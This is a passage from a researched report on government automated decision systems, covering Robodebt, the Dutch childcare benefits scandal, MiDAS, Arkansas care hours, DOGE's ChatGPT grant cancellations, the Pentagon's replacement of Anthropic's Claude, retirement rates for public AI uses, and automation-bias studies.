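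In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer inside the Dutch tax authority, wrote in a memo that it had acted unlawfully towards one group of parents and should compensate them. Her superiors put the memo aside, and the public learned of it only in 2020. That December a committee of the Dutch House of Representatives published its findings in *Unprecedented injustice* (2020). DutchNews.nl's *'Unparalleled wrong' was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020) reports that the committee held ministers, civil servants, parliament and judges partly responsible.

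The cabinet resigned in January 2021. By then the tax authority had labelled at least 10,000 people as fraudsters, and the government had promised them at least €30,000 each (DutchNews.nl, 2021). A second inquiry put the number of accused parents in the tens of thousands and warned that the same thing could happen again (DutchNews.nl, *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives*, 2024). Resignation was a mild penalty for the prime minister, Mark Rutte, who stayed on as caretaker, saw his party come first in the election two months later, and led the country until 2024. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority.

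### Home care in Arkansas

Arkansas pays for attendants who help severely disabled people at home with tasks such as washing, dressing and eating. Until 2016, nurses assessed each person and used their judgement to recommend how many hours of help to provide. The state's Department of Human Services then introduced an algorithm that used answers to a long questionnaire to put each person in a group, which determined their hours. The people who sued said the change had cut their hours by an average of 43 per cent, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), a summary of a state Supreme Court ruling in their favour. These people had a reason to sue, so their average probably overstates the effect on everyone else.

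Some of the cuts were errors. The journalist Colin Lecher reported in The Verge in 2018 that the software had handled cerebral palsy incorrectly and assigned hundreds of people the wrong number of hours. The state discovered this only because of the lawsuit.

Stopping the algorithm took several attempts. Two recipients went to federal court in 2016, the year the cuts began, and Judge Marshall issued an order in their case that year. In May 2018 a state judge, Wendell Griffen, barred the department from using the algorithm because it had not given the public proper notice. His ban left open whether the algorithm was any good. The department adopted an emergency rule and kept using the algorithm. Griffen held it in contempt of court for "willful defiance", but the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reports that the state Supreme Court overturned the contempt finding by five votes to two, because the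 emergency rule had complied with his order.

The department used the system until the end of 2018 and then replaced it. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account from the claimants' side, describes the replacement as technically simpler but still algorithmic, and alleges that it classed 30 per cent of the people on the programme as ineligible for any care.

### MiDAS in Michigan

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013 at a cost of $47 million, according to Boing Boing (2016). The system looked for conflicts between what claimants and employers had reported. In some cases it spread a worker's earnings evenly over a period, as Robodebt did. It could then send the claimant a questionnaire, treat a missing answer as evidence of fraud and impose a penalty without an employee looking at the case.

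Michigan's automated unemployment claims system flagged 53,633 cases as fraud by mid-2015. The quoted error rates differ because they refer to different cases. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that 93 per cent of the findings in an initial state review were wrong. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) gives 92 per cent, but that is a share of appeals, and people who know they are innocent are more likely to appeal. The broadest figure comes from the agency's final review of more than 62,000 cases in which nobody had appealed. The agency reversed about 44,000, or 70 per cent, and refunded $20.8 million, according to WKAR (2017).

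Robert Charette broke that total down in IEEE Spectrum in 2018. MiDAS decided 40,195 of the cases alone, and 85 per cent of those findings were wrong. Employees played some part in the other 22,589, of which 44 per cent were wrong, still a terrible error rate for fraud findings. The two groups add up to about 44,100 wrong findings, which matches the agency's total. Human involvement seems to have roughly halved the error rate, although employees may have received different kinds of cases.

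Claimants sued in federal court in April 2015, and by August the agency had stopped issuing fraud findings that no employee had reviewed. The administration later moved the agency's director to another post. A separate class action for about 3,000 people ended in a $20 million settlement, which a court did not approve until January 2024 (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*).

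### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

The best-documented case involving a language model concerns the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a US agency that funds scholars, museums and libraries. In early 2025, two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting group that President Trump had just created, looked for NEH grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). One, Justin Fox, gave ChatGPT descriptions of hundreds of grants and asked of each, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He testified that he hadn't defined DEI for the model and didn't know how it interpreted the term, according to IBTimes UK's *DOGE Used ChatGPT to Cut $100 Million in Humanities Grants*.

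*A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) reports that ChatGPT flagged a whaling museum that wanted to offer visitors an inclusive experience, and a documentary about the Colfax Massacre because the event had "significantly impacted Black civil rights". In April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. Scholarly associations sued the following month, and on 7 May 2026 Judge Colleen McMahon permanently blocked the cancellations as unconstitutional.

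The government argued that ChatGPT's answers had not tainted the officials' own decisions. McMahon replied that ChatGPT was the government's "chosen instrument", because DOGE had picked the tool, written the question and set the criterion. Under this reasoning, officials have little room to shift blame to a machine.

The model's influence is harder to establish. Ascher writes that DOGE adopted the model's answers wholesale, whereas IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk-Backed DOGE 'Blatantly Used' ChatGPT and DEI, LGBTQ Keywords* notes that staff also searched for keywords and that agency leaders reportedly had the final say. People who wanted to cancel these grants might have cancelled many of them without the model. The case is also weaker evidence about standing systems than the other four, because it was a single burst of decisions.

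### The five cases compared

| | Robodebt | Dutch benefits | Arkansas | MiDAS | Humanities grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the system computed | Average income, then a debt | Risk score for each application | Care group, then weekly hours | Conflicts in records, then a fraud finding | Whether a grant related to DEI |
| Staff replaced or overruled | Compliance officers replaced, lawyers overruled | None replaced, a lawyer overruled | Nurses' judgement replaced | Claims staff replaced in many cases | Expert reviewers bypassed, acting head overruled |
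| People affected | About 433,000 | Tens of thousands of parents | Probably thousands | About 44,000 findings reversed | Recipients of over 1,400 grants |
| Launch | Pilot in 2015, in full in September 2016 | 2013 | 2016 | October 2013 | Early 2025 |
| First documented warning | Late 2014 | March 2017 | 2016 | April 2015 | May 2025 |
| Halt | November 2019 | October 2019 for the repayment rule, by 2020 for the model | End of 2018 | August 2015 for unreviewed findings | May 2026 |
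| Years from warning to halt | About 5 | About 3 | 2 to 3 | About 0.3 | 1 |
| Who stopped it | Minister, after court cases | Top administrative court (rule), tax authority (model) | State court, then the department | The agency, during a lawsuit | Federal court |
| Who was punished | Two officials found corrupt, neither referred to prosecutors | Cabinet resigned | Nobody, after the contempt finding fell | Director moved to another post | No reported penalty |

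The figure of 433,000 is the number of people the government raised unlawful debts against. It comes from *Accountability and justice*, which argues for holding the Royal Commission. The dates of the warnings are the earliest clear ones on record, but someone may well have complained before then.

The interval has little to do with how complicated the system was. Robodebt was the simplest of the five but lasted longest after the first warning, because that warning stayed inside the government for years. Once Robodebt reached the Federal Court, it lasted less than a year. A lawsuit was the only challenge that officials in these cases couldn't quietly ignore, though it didn't guarantee a quick end, as the Arkansas case shows.

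They put aside their colleagues' objections more easily. The Australian lawyers and Sandra Palmen raised the legal problem in writing. Michael McDonald, the acting head of the NEH, did not think that an anthology of Jewish writing about the Holocaust had anything to do with DEI, but DOGE overruled him. Kulveit and colleagues hope that human staff restrain the state, but in these three cases the staff didn't restrain it enough. This is a biased sample, however, because there is usually no scandal or inquiry when an official's objection succeeds, so we mostly hear about the objections that failed.

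Withnell and Wilson were senior officials with careers to protect, but both deliberately misled other public bodies. We can't know their motives for certain, but career concerns can encourage officials to conceal information if the people who decide promotions want a policy to go ahead.

### Where the secrecy came from

Robodebt's method takes one sentence to explain, so it doesn't fit critics' frequent description of automated decisions as black boxes, which suggests that the mathematics is too complicated to follow. But the debt notices did not explain the method, and officials left it out of the Cabinet proposal. They also deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number out of the letters so that people would have to respond online. The tribunal didn't publish the decisions that went against the department.

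In the Dutch case, a trained model gave officials a score without a reason, and the officials then took money from parents without giving them a reason either. In Arkansas, people couldn't easily work out how their answers led to a number of hours, and the state had introduced the algorithm without adequate public notice. In Michigan, the state auditor found that in 2014 the agency had failed to properly notify the people it accused, so they couldn't appeal in time.

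Trade secrecy seems to have mattered least. Michigan and Arkansas both bought software from outside suppliers, which may have made errors harder to find, but the Australian and Dutch governments were hiding their own conduct.

ChatGPT is the most opaque of these systems, since nobody can trace exactly why it gave a particular answer. But the humanities case produced an unusually clear record, because DOGE's criterion and the model's replies were both written in plain English. Ascher notes that such direct evidence of discrimination is extremely rare in constitutional cases. The replies may not reflect what actually produced each classification, but the court only needed to know what officials had asked for and what they had accepted.

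The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies publish their business rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them. Publication would probably have exposed Robodebt within days, since any social security lawyer could have spotted the problem. It would have helped the Dutch parents less, because an expert might have noticed that the model used nationality but couldn't have learned from the model that officials were ruining families over small mistakes.

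### Large errors by people

Critics of automation usually leave out programmes in which people made mistakes on a similar scale. In a 2026 comment on the United Arab Emirates' plan, Ramos and Stojmenova Duh argue that a caseworker's mistake harms one person while an AI agent's can harm thousands before anyone notices. This is true of a slip, such as misreading a payslip, but much less true of a mistake in the instructions, which every caseworker will follow. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh also write that a self-learning system in the Netherlands wrongly accused roughly 35,000 families, but the model only chose whom to check, and officials made the accusations.

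People at the Michigan agency that used MiDAS also made an enormous error themselves. During the pandemic, the agency's leaders set up invalid procedures for deciding who qualified for federal unemployment benefits. WKAR's *Auditor General's report finds UIA overpaid nearly $4 billion in unemployment claims* (2021) reports that more than 347,000 people received money and were later found ineligible. That is about eight times the number of fraud findings that the agency had reversed after MiDAS. According to WDET's *Michigan Unemployment Agency Overpays $3.9 Billion in Improper Benefits, Audit Says*, the auditor found that the leaders' actions had "directly contributed" to the problem and that they had been slow to deal with warnings from their own staff and the federal government. Bridge Michigan reports that two directors resigned. The harm was different, because paying someone too much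 is generally less cruel than falsely accusing them of fraud.

In 2015, Australian staff also ran a manual version of Robodebt, which used the same unconfirmed tax data to raise debts when people didn't respond. In Britain, Home Office officials demanded years of documents from Commonwealth citizens who had lived in the country legally since childhood, and treated many who couldn't produce them as illegal immigrants. The department wrongly detained or deported some of them before the Windrush scandal became public in 2018. Caseworkers forced the Windrush generation to prove their innocence, as Ramos and Stojmenova Duh warn AI systems do to citizens.

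These reports suggest that correlated errors, meaning mistakes that many decision-makers make on the same cases, often start with a policy. Automation then makes it easy to apply the policy to everyone. The Point's *AI has been a flimsy excuse for government laziness, underfunding and secrecy* (2026) similarly argues that people decided on Robodebt and automated data-matching made it possible. The reports don't show that people and machines are equally likely to err, since only Charette's figures for Michigan compare error rates on similar files.

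### What it took to stop them

Governments or courts eventually stopped all five systems. This is evidence against the claim that a government can't remove such systems once it depends on them, especially since Robodebt was supposed to save large sums and ministers had publicly defended it for almost three years.

However, the way these cases became famous makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose a hundred faulty systems are in use and courts stop ten of them. Investigators and journalists will mostly study those ten, and readers will conclude that governments always stop faulty systems in the end. The other ninety have no halt date and wouldn't appear in the table. For the same reason, the intervals in the table are probably shorter than is typical for faulty systems. We also can't use five failures to estimate how often automated decisions go wrong, or how often governments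 drop automated systems, because that requires a count that includes the systems nobody has heard of.

Stopping was also easier in some cases than it would be for most public services. An agency can stop raising dubious debts without finding anyone else to raise them, and blocking the NEH cancellations didn't require anyone to repeat ChatGPT's work. But Arkansas still had to decide every year how many hours of care people would get, so it replaced one algorithm with another.

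Michigan quickly ended MiDAS's unreviewed fraud findings, but its Unemployment Insurance Agency kept using the system for ordinary claims. In December 2023, more than eight years later, the agency's *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed* (2023) still described replacing its "antiquated" system as a plan. Bridge Michigan reports that the agency awarded the consulting firm Deloitte a $78 million contract for a new system, which would take two years to put into operation.

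The Australian case gives more reason to think that people can take work back from an automated system. When Robodebt's online system failed, the department brought in large numbers of temporary staff to handle enquiries. This undermined the savings but showed that a government can find people quickly when it has to. The department also still employed compliance officers who knew how to investigate a discrepancy, because they had done so routinely not long before. Robodebt lasted about four years, the Arkansas algorithm three and MiDAS's unreviewed findings less than two. In the hypothetical office that loses a tenth of its remaining caseworkers each year, about two-thirds would still be there after four years. Far fewer would remain if a system worked well enough to avoid the courts for fifteen years.

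## How often public AI systems are dropped, replaced or kept

*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) identified 61 automated decision systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. To look beyond the famous failures, researchers at Cardiff University's Data Justice Lab spent much of 2020 asking experts in different countries for examples and searching news stories, government documents and websites.

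Only 31 of the 61 systems had gone into use. Public bodies dropped nine more after a pilot and three during development. The remaining 18 entries are bans or moratoriums that apparently came before any use. Many of these cover facial recognition by the police, although some forces may already have tried it through a supplier such as Clearview AI. Such a ban shows that a city can refuse to delegate a decision, which is much easier than taking the decision back from a machine after relying on it for years.

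| Reason that contributed to the decision | Systems |
|---|---|
| Doubts inside government about whether the system worked | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society groups | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Concern inside government about privacy, fairness or discrimination | 13 |
| Critical official review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 |
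| Other | 5 |
| The company withdrew the system | 3 |

The reasons overlap, with an average of 2.4 per system. The most common was the government's own doubts about effectiveness, which played a part in half of the 61 cases. For example, the German state of Baden-Württemberg invited outside researchers to evaluate PRECOBS, a program that predicts where burglaries will happen, and then decided not to adopt it. Cases like Robodebt, in which officials defend a system until a court stops them, leave a different impression.

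Outside pressure mattered more once a system was in use. Of the 31 systems that had reached that stage, 18 ended after a government review or a legal challenge, so governments dropped at most 13 without either.

"Legal action" also covers more than lawsuits. In nine of the 19 cases, city councils voted to ban facial recognition or predictive policing after years of campaigning. These votes are the clearest examples in the collection of elected politicians deciding what to delegate, although some votes came before any system was running.

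The study's case histories give dates for 12 tools, which lasted between one and 11 years, with a median of four. Some of these periods include planning and pilots. As with Robodebt and the other four failures, these periods are probably shorter than is typical, because the list leaves out tools still running when the research ended in September 2020.

### Why the collections give no rate

A later study, *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), breaks abandonment into six types of event and identifies seven factors that affect it, partly by comparing algorithms that organisations abandoned within days with others that took months or years. It relies on public material such as news articles and the results of records requests. The researchers suspect that organisations also had undisclosed reasons, such as financial projections. If so, collections based on public material may be missing routine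 systems that an agency dropped to save money, without anyone protesting.

We cannot calculate a cancellation rate from either study. That would require dividing the number of systems public bodies dropped in a year by the number they had in use, and Redden and colleagues point out that most of the governments they studied publish no register of automated systems. The 31 cancellations would be 10 per cent of the total if those governments had 310 systems in use, but only 1 per cent if they had 3,100. Either figure would also cover several years rather than being an annual rate.

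### What the American inventory adds

The United States has come closest to publishing how often public AI systems are dropped. Federal agencies must report how they use AI, and the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) combines their reports into one inventory. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that the 2025 inventory, published in April 2026, lists 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, which had deployed or piloted 1,818 of them. FedScoop reports that agencies had retired roughly 9 per cent of the 3,611, or about 325.

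That percentage isn't a yearly rate, because the total includes nearly 1,500 projects that hadn't reached a pilot. The table shows how the percentage changes with the denominator.

| Retired uses as a share of | Calculation | Result | What must be true for this to be a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All uses in the 2025 inventory | 325 ÷ 3,611 | 9% | All 3,611 were running when the year began, which is false |
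| All uses in the 2024 inventory | 325 ÷ 1,757 | 18% | All 1,757 were running, and all 325 came from that list and stopped within a year |
| Uses that had reached a pilot | 325 ÷ (1,818 + 325) | 15% | Every retired use had reached a pilot, and all stopped in the same year |

Even the 2024 total is uncertain. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts it at 1,757 and the increase to 2025 at 105 per cent. FedScoop reports an increase of nearly 70 per cent, which implies a 2024 total of about 2,100. The higher total may include entries that agencies added late, and using it would lower the 18 per cent figure to about 15 per cent.

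A yearly retirement rate in the teens seems a reasonable guess, but it could be well off in either direction. Agencies may have counted projects they never launched as retired, which would make the estimate too high, or deleted discontinued projects without marking them as retired, which would make it too low.

Even a rate of 9 per cent would be more than twice the yearly rate at which Lewis found American agencies end. That isn't surprising, since an entry in the inventory may be as small as a chatbot that summarises documents, and an agency can switch one off without an act of Congress. The two counts also differ on replacements. Lewis often counted an agency as terminated when a successor took over its work, but an AI use can presumably stay in the inventory when the agency switches to a different company's model. When an agency does retire a use, the total doesn't show whether staff,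 another system or nobody took over the work.

The inventory also has large gaps. It leaves out the Defense Department and parts of the intelligence community. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies report commercial off-the-shelf AI in consolidated form instead of listing each use. Brookings found that the number of agencies submitting uses rose from 21 in 2023 to 41 in 2025, so part of the inventory's growth comes from more agencies reporting. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has told 15 agencies to correct or complete their inventories.

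British records are less useful for this purpose. The UK launched a standard for publishing information about algorithmic tools in November 2021, but Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 published records in January 2025. That is too few to show how many tools departments use or how many they have dropped.

### Old software that nobody has managed to remove

Governments keep some computer systems long after they want to replace them. GAO's *Agencies Need to Develop Modernization Plans for Critical Legacy Systems* (2019) examined ten federal systems that particularly needed replacing and were about 8 to 51 years old. The UK's National Audit Office reported in *Government cyber resilience* (2025) that departments were still using at least 228 outdated "legacy" systems and didn't know how vulnerable these were to attack.

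Most of these systems are ordinary software, but they show why removal is difficult. An old benefits or tax system contains decades of rules and exceptions, some of them recorded nowhere else. A new system has to reproduce them, usually while the old one keeps running, and the government pays for both. GAO also warned that fewer and fewer people can maintain programs in old languages such as COBOL. An agency can therefore lose the people who understand the software as well as those who once did the work by hand.

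GAO recommended that agencies plan newer systems. After fifty years, hardly anyone would consider giving the work back to clerks. The age of these systems is good evidence that replacing software can be slow, but it shows little about whether governments wanted people to make the decisions again.

Language models may be easier to replace, because an agency can send the same written instructions to another company's model and get a usable answer. Replacement gets harder as the agency connects the model to its databases, tailors its instructions to that model and buys other software built around it.

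### Staff cuts at the General Services Administration

Ending a delegation is harder if the staff have left, as in the earlier example of an office that stops hiring caseworkers. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles property, purchasing and technology for much of the US government, cut staff before it introduced much of its automation. In March 2025 the agency laid off almost everyone in the Washington-area office of its chief financial officer and told its technology unit to expect a 50 per cent cut, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA continues slow drip of RIFs, nearly wiping out entire offices* (2025). That summer, GSA's acting head, Stephen Ehikian, told Government Executive (2025) that its AI tools were "not about eliminating workers".

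By April 2026 GSA was aiming to automate and save a million hours of work (Washington Technology, *GSA No. 2 talks ‘million hours challenge,’ scaling agency AI efforts*, 2026). Its deputy administrator, Michael Lynch, has since claimed savings of about 900,000 hours. FEDmanager's *GSA Reports Massive Jump in AI Use* attributes only about 400,000 of these to automation. The rest came from employees who pointed out processes that GSA could improve, and improvements such as dropping an unnecessary form don't make an agency dependent on AI.

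Guava News' *GSA Aims to Automate 1 Million Work Hours After 40% Workforce Reduction* (2026) puts the staff cut at nearly 40 per cent. This figure is less reliable than the million-hour target, which comes from GSA's own leadership. If it is right, about 4,800 of GSA's roughly 12,000 employees would have left. At 2,080 paid hours each, they account for about ten million hours a year. Saving a million hours every year, the equivalent of about 480 full-time jobs, would make up for only about a tenth of the lost staff time.

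AI doesn't seem to have replaced most of these people. GSA lost them first and now uses software partly to cope without them. Either way, a future administration that wants people to do the work again will have to recruit and train them.

### An order to stop using one company's models

In 2026 a political dispute tested how quickly the US government could replace an AI system it already relied on. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first leading AI developer to put its models on classified government networks. It refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose and argued that the military should decide how to use what it buys.

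On 27 February President Trump ordered most agencies to stop using Anthropic's products immediately and gave the Pentagon six months, PBS reported. On 3 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), the Pentagon then ordered all Anthropic products removed from its systems within 180 days, which was 30 August if counted from 3 March.

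Civilian agencies began switching within days. Reuters' *State Department switches to OpenAI as US agencies start phasing out Anthropic* (2026) reports that the departments of State, Treasury, and Health and Human Services told staff on 2 March to stop using Claude. The State Department moved its internal chatbot, StateChat, to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Defense One (2026) reported that the new model's training data ended in May 2024, 13 months earlier than Claude's, so the quick switch left staff with a less up-to-date model. Employees who had built custom versions on Claude had until 6 March to move them, according to Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (2026).

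A Treasury spokesman told FedScoop that about 100 engineers who used Anthropic's products for coding had moved "easily" to alternatives. He had a reason to make the change sound painless, but his claim is plausible because an engineer who changes coding assistants keeps the same code and still understands it.

The Pentagon needed much longer. Claude was part of the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform on which the military organises satellite images, drone footage and other intelligence. In mid-March the Pentagon's chief AI officer said it would take more than a month just to start moving away from the Anthropic products used in operations against Iran (Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026)).

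Officials and the BBC's sources disagree about whether Maven had stopped using Claude. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Under Secretary Emil Michael as saying on 10 September that about 90 per cent of the work on classified systems had moved off Anthropic's products, and that Maven had moved "months ago". On 5 October the Pentagon told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. But people familiar with the matter told the BBC that the military had still been using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran, and described Claude as embedded in Maven (*Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, republished by MyJoyOnline). Michael was defending his department's record, and several of the BBC's sources were anonymous, so it is hard to know whom to believe about Maven.

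By the official account, removal was completed 220 days after the president's order, about five weeks past the deadline. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the delay showed such systems "are not just plug and play". The war with Iran may also have made officials reluctant to change a tool they were relying on. Seven months is still quick for government computing. Michigan, for example, allowed two years to get its replacement for MiDAS running.

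### What the courts protected

Anthropic sued, and on 26 March Judge Rita Lin in California paused the president's directive (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*, 2026). GSA then restored Claude to its AI platform and its list of approved products (GSA, 2026).

In a sense, the order protected the company more than the model. Judge Lin wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude" (Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026)). She objected to measures that seemed designed to punish Anthropic. The company won back the chance to sell to agencies, but they remained free to choose another supplier. Lisa Cook, by contrast, won an order that kept her in her job at the Federal Reserve.

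The later rulings differed. On 27 August Lin set aside the Pentagon's designation under one law because Anthropic had enforced its contract terms in good faith and hadn't committed sabotage. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under another law. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026), but held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks could count as manipulating the product whatever the motive. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

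The appeals court's reasoning matters for any vendor that wants to limit what a government does with its model. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI will remove officials who might refuse an order. In this case a vendor refused and built part of its refusal into the model, but that restrained the Pentagon only until it could switch suppliers. According to Scientific American, OpenAI announced a deal for the military's classified networks within hours of the blacklisting. The magazine also reports that OpenAI first accepted the Pentagon's terms, then hastily added limits on surveillance after protests. A vendor's refusal therefore restrains a government more when rival vendors would refuse too.

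### Replacing the model and taking the work back

The agencies that dropped Claude mostly gave its work to other companies' models. State chose OpenAI's, Health and Human Services pointed staff to ChatGPT and Gemini, and Treasury's engineers were using tools from OpenAI and Google. The Pentagon has signed contracts with Google, xAI and OpenAI. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reports that the portal military staff use for unclassified work added two more models. Michael told reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute, and that the Pentagon's first priority was to have several.

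The Anthropic case is therefore about replacing one AI delegate with another. It suggests that a government can do this in days when the AI is a chatbot and in months when other software depends on it, provided that rivals offer models of similar quality. It doesn't show whether analysts could work without any model. GAO's old systems are also about replacement, and they show how hard it can be to swap one computer system for another.

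The evidence about ending a delegation comes mostly from the cancelled systems. Durham police in England used a tool called HART between 2016 and 2020 to predict whether suspects would reoffend. Officers still made the decisions, so the force could drop the tool without hiring anyone. Several other cancelled tools also scored people for staff who remained in their jobs. The 325 retired federal uses may include some harder cases, in which employees resumed work a system had taken over, but the total doesn't separate these from replacements or abandoned pilots. GSA's staff cuts affect how much it would cost to end a delegation later, but GSA hasn't tried to end one.

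## Experiments and surveys on officials and citizens

Like the police in Durham, many governments try to control AI by leaving the final decision to officials, and laws on human review sometimes require this. The arrangement works only if officials judge the AI's advice for themselves and could still do the job without it.

### Whether officials check a machine less than a colleague

Officials also depend on advice from human experts, so a fair test compares AI advice with the same advice from a human expert. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three such experiments in 2023, all run in the Netherlands. Participants judged teachers using a prediction of each teacher's performance, which other evidence contradicted. The prediction came from an algorithm for some participants and from a human expert for others.

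Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for automation bias by checking whether people stuck to an algorithm's prediction more often than to an expert's. They found no sign of this in three experiments, with 605 participants in the first, 904 in the second and 1,345 civil servants in the third.

Among the 904, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found that people followed the prediction more readily when it was a low score for a teacher from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Whether a machine or a person had supplied the prediction made no significant difference. They call this pattern "selective adherence". Counting how often officials overrule a system can miss it, because an official may reject plenty of advice and still accept whatever fits her prejudices. The civil servants did not show this pattern, but they took part shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, which had probably made them more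 alert to discrimination.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, asked 236 cadets at West Point, which trains future US Army officers, to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. The cadets had seven or ten seconds for each aircraft. They then usually received a recommendation, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The researchers told them that the recommendation came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and that this adviser had either been extensively tested or was still in training.

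| Share of answers changed after advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| From an AI algorithm | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| From a human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| From an extensively tested adviser | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| From an adviser still in training | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The figures for the public come from 702 people of similar age and education in nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022. Neither group distinguished much between the machine adviser and the human one. The cadets did pay attention to how well tested the adviser was, as a sensible user should. The paper's summary statistics give rates about twice as high for both groups, so the comparison between the groups is more reliable than the rates themselves.

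Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the cadets' better judgement, but the cadets were also much better at the task. In practice rounds they identified 77 per cent of aircraft correctly, against 52 per cent for the public, and guessing would give about 50 per cent. Someone who is more or less guessing has good reason to take advice, so the public's willingness to switch isn't necessarily a bias. Even so, in the easier rounds, where people could check the answer against a guide, the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9 per cent of the trials analysed.

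Real officials sometimes do better than these experiments suggest. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screen reports of child abuse see a risk score for each family. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined how they responded when a technical fault caused the software to display some wrong scores. The staff followed wrong scores less often than correct ones, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from the score. They could do this because they had other information about the family, which an official with 210 files a day and no time to read them would mostly lack.

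This evidence suggests that working conditions matter a great deal, but it does not support the claim that officials generally trust a machine more than a human expert. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that automation bias persists with newer AI tools, but that its strength appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is. An official who has to defend her decisions may therefore check more carefully. This is a reason to keep officials involved whose careers and reputations are at stake, since an AI system has neither.

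### Good systems and persuasive ones

A more accurate system may receive less scrutiny. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied.

Suppose an official carefully reads 21 files a day, or 105 a week. If the system is wrong in 1 per cent of cases, she will find about one mistake a week. If it is wrong in 0.1 per cent, she will find one roughly every ten weeks, and may reasonably decide that reading the files is a waste of time. The agency is probably better off with the more accurate system, but it can't count on her to notice if that system gets worse.

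People can also show what researchers call algorithm aversion, rejecting a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than the alternative. A rule that encourages officials to overrule a system more often could therefore make decisions worse.

Language models add another difficulty because they can supply an argument for a wrong answer. The most useful evidence comes from business. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) studied 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom could use GPT-4. They chose one business problem because GPT-4 tended to get it wrong. Consultants with access to GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to solve it than those without.

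Models have improved greatly since then, and a current one might well solve that problem. But a fluent wrong answer can probably still mislead trained professionals who could have found the right one themselves. The experiment had no group that received equally fluent bad advice from a senior colleague, so it can't show that language models mislead people more than human experts do.

### Skills after the machine arrives

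The best-known recent evidence on lost skills comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that had begun using AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. From then on, doctors used the AI in some examinations but not others, depending on the date. The study compared examinations done without AI before and after the AI was introduced.

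Before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent). Afterwards they found at least one in 145 of 648 patients (22.4 per cent). All the doctors were experienced, and the rate fell within about three months.

That is surprisingly quick for a loss of skill, and there are other possible explanations. The centres carried out many more examinations in the second period, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of examinations, below the original rate without it, so perhaps fewer of the later patients had adenomas. The study gives reason to worry about skills, but it doesn't establish how much of the fall was due to relying on AI.

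Caseworkers, like endoscopists, can get worse at their work without noticing, because they may never learn that they wrongly refused a claim or, in the endoscopist's case, missed a growth. But these endoscopists still performed every examination themselves, whereas a caseworker whose agency automates all its decisions gets no practice, and the rules she once knew keep changing. She can reread the rules in a manual, but a manual wouldn't help an endoscopist much in recognising a faint growth on a screen.

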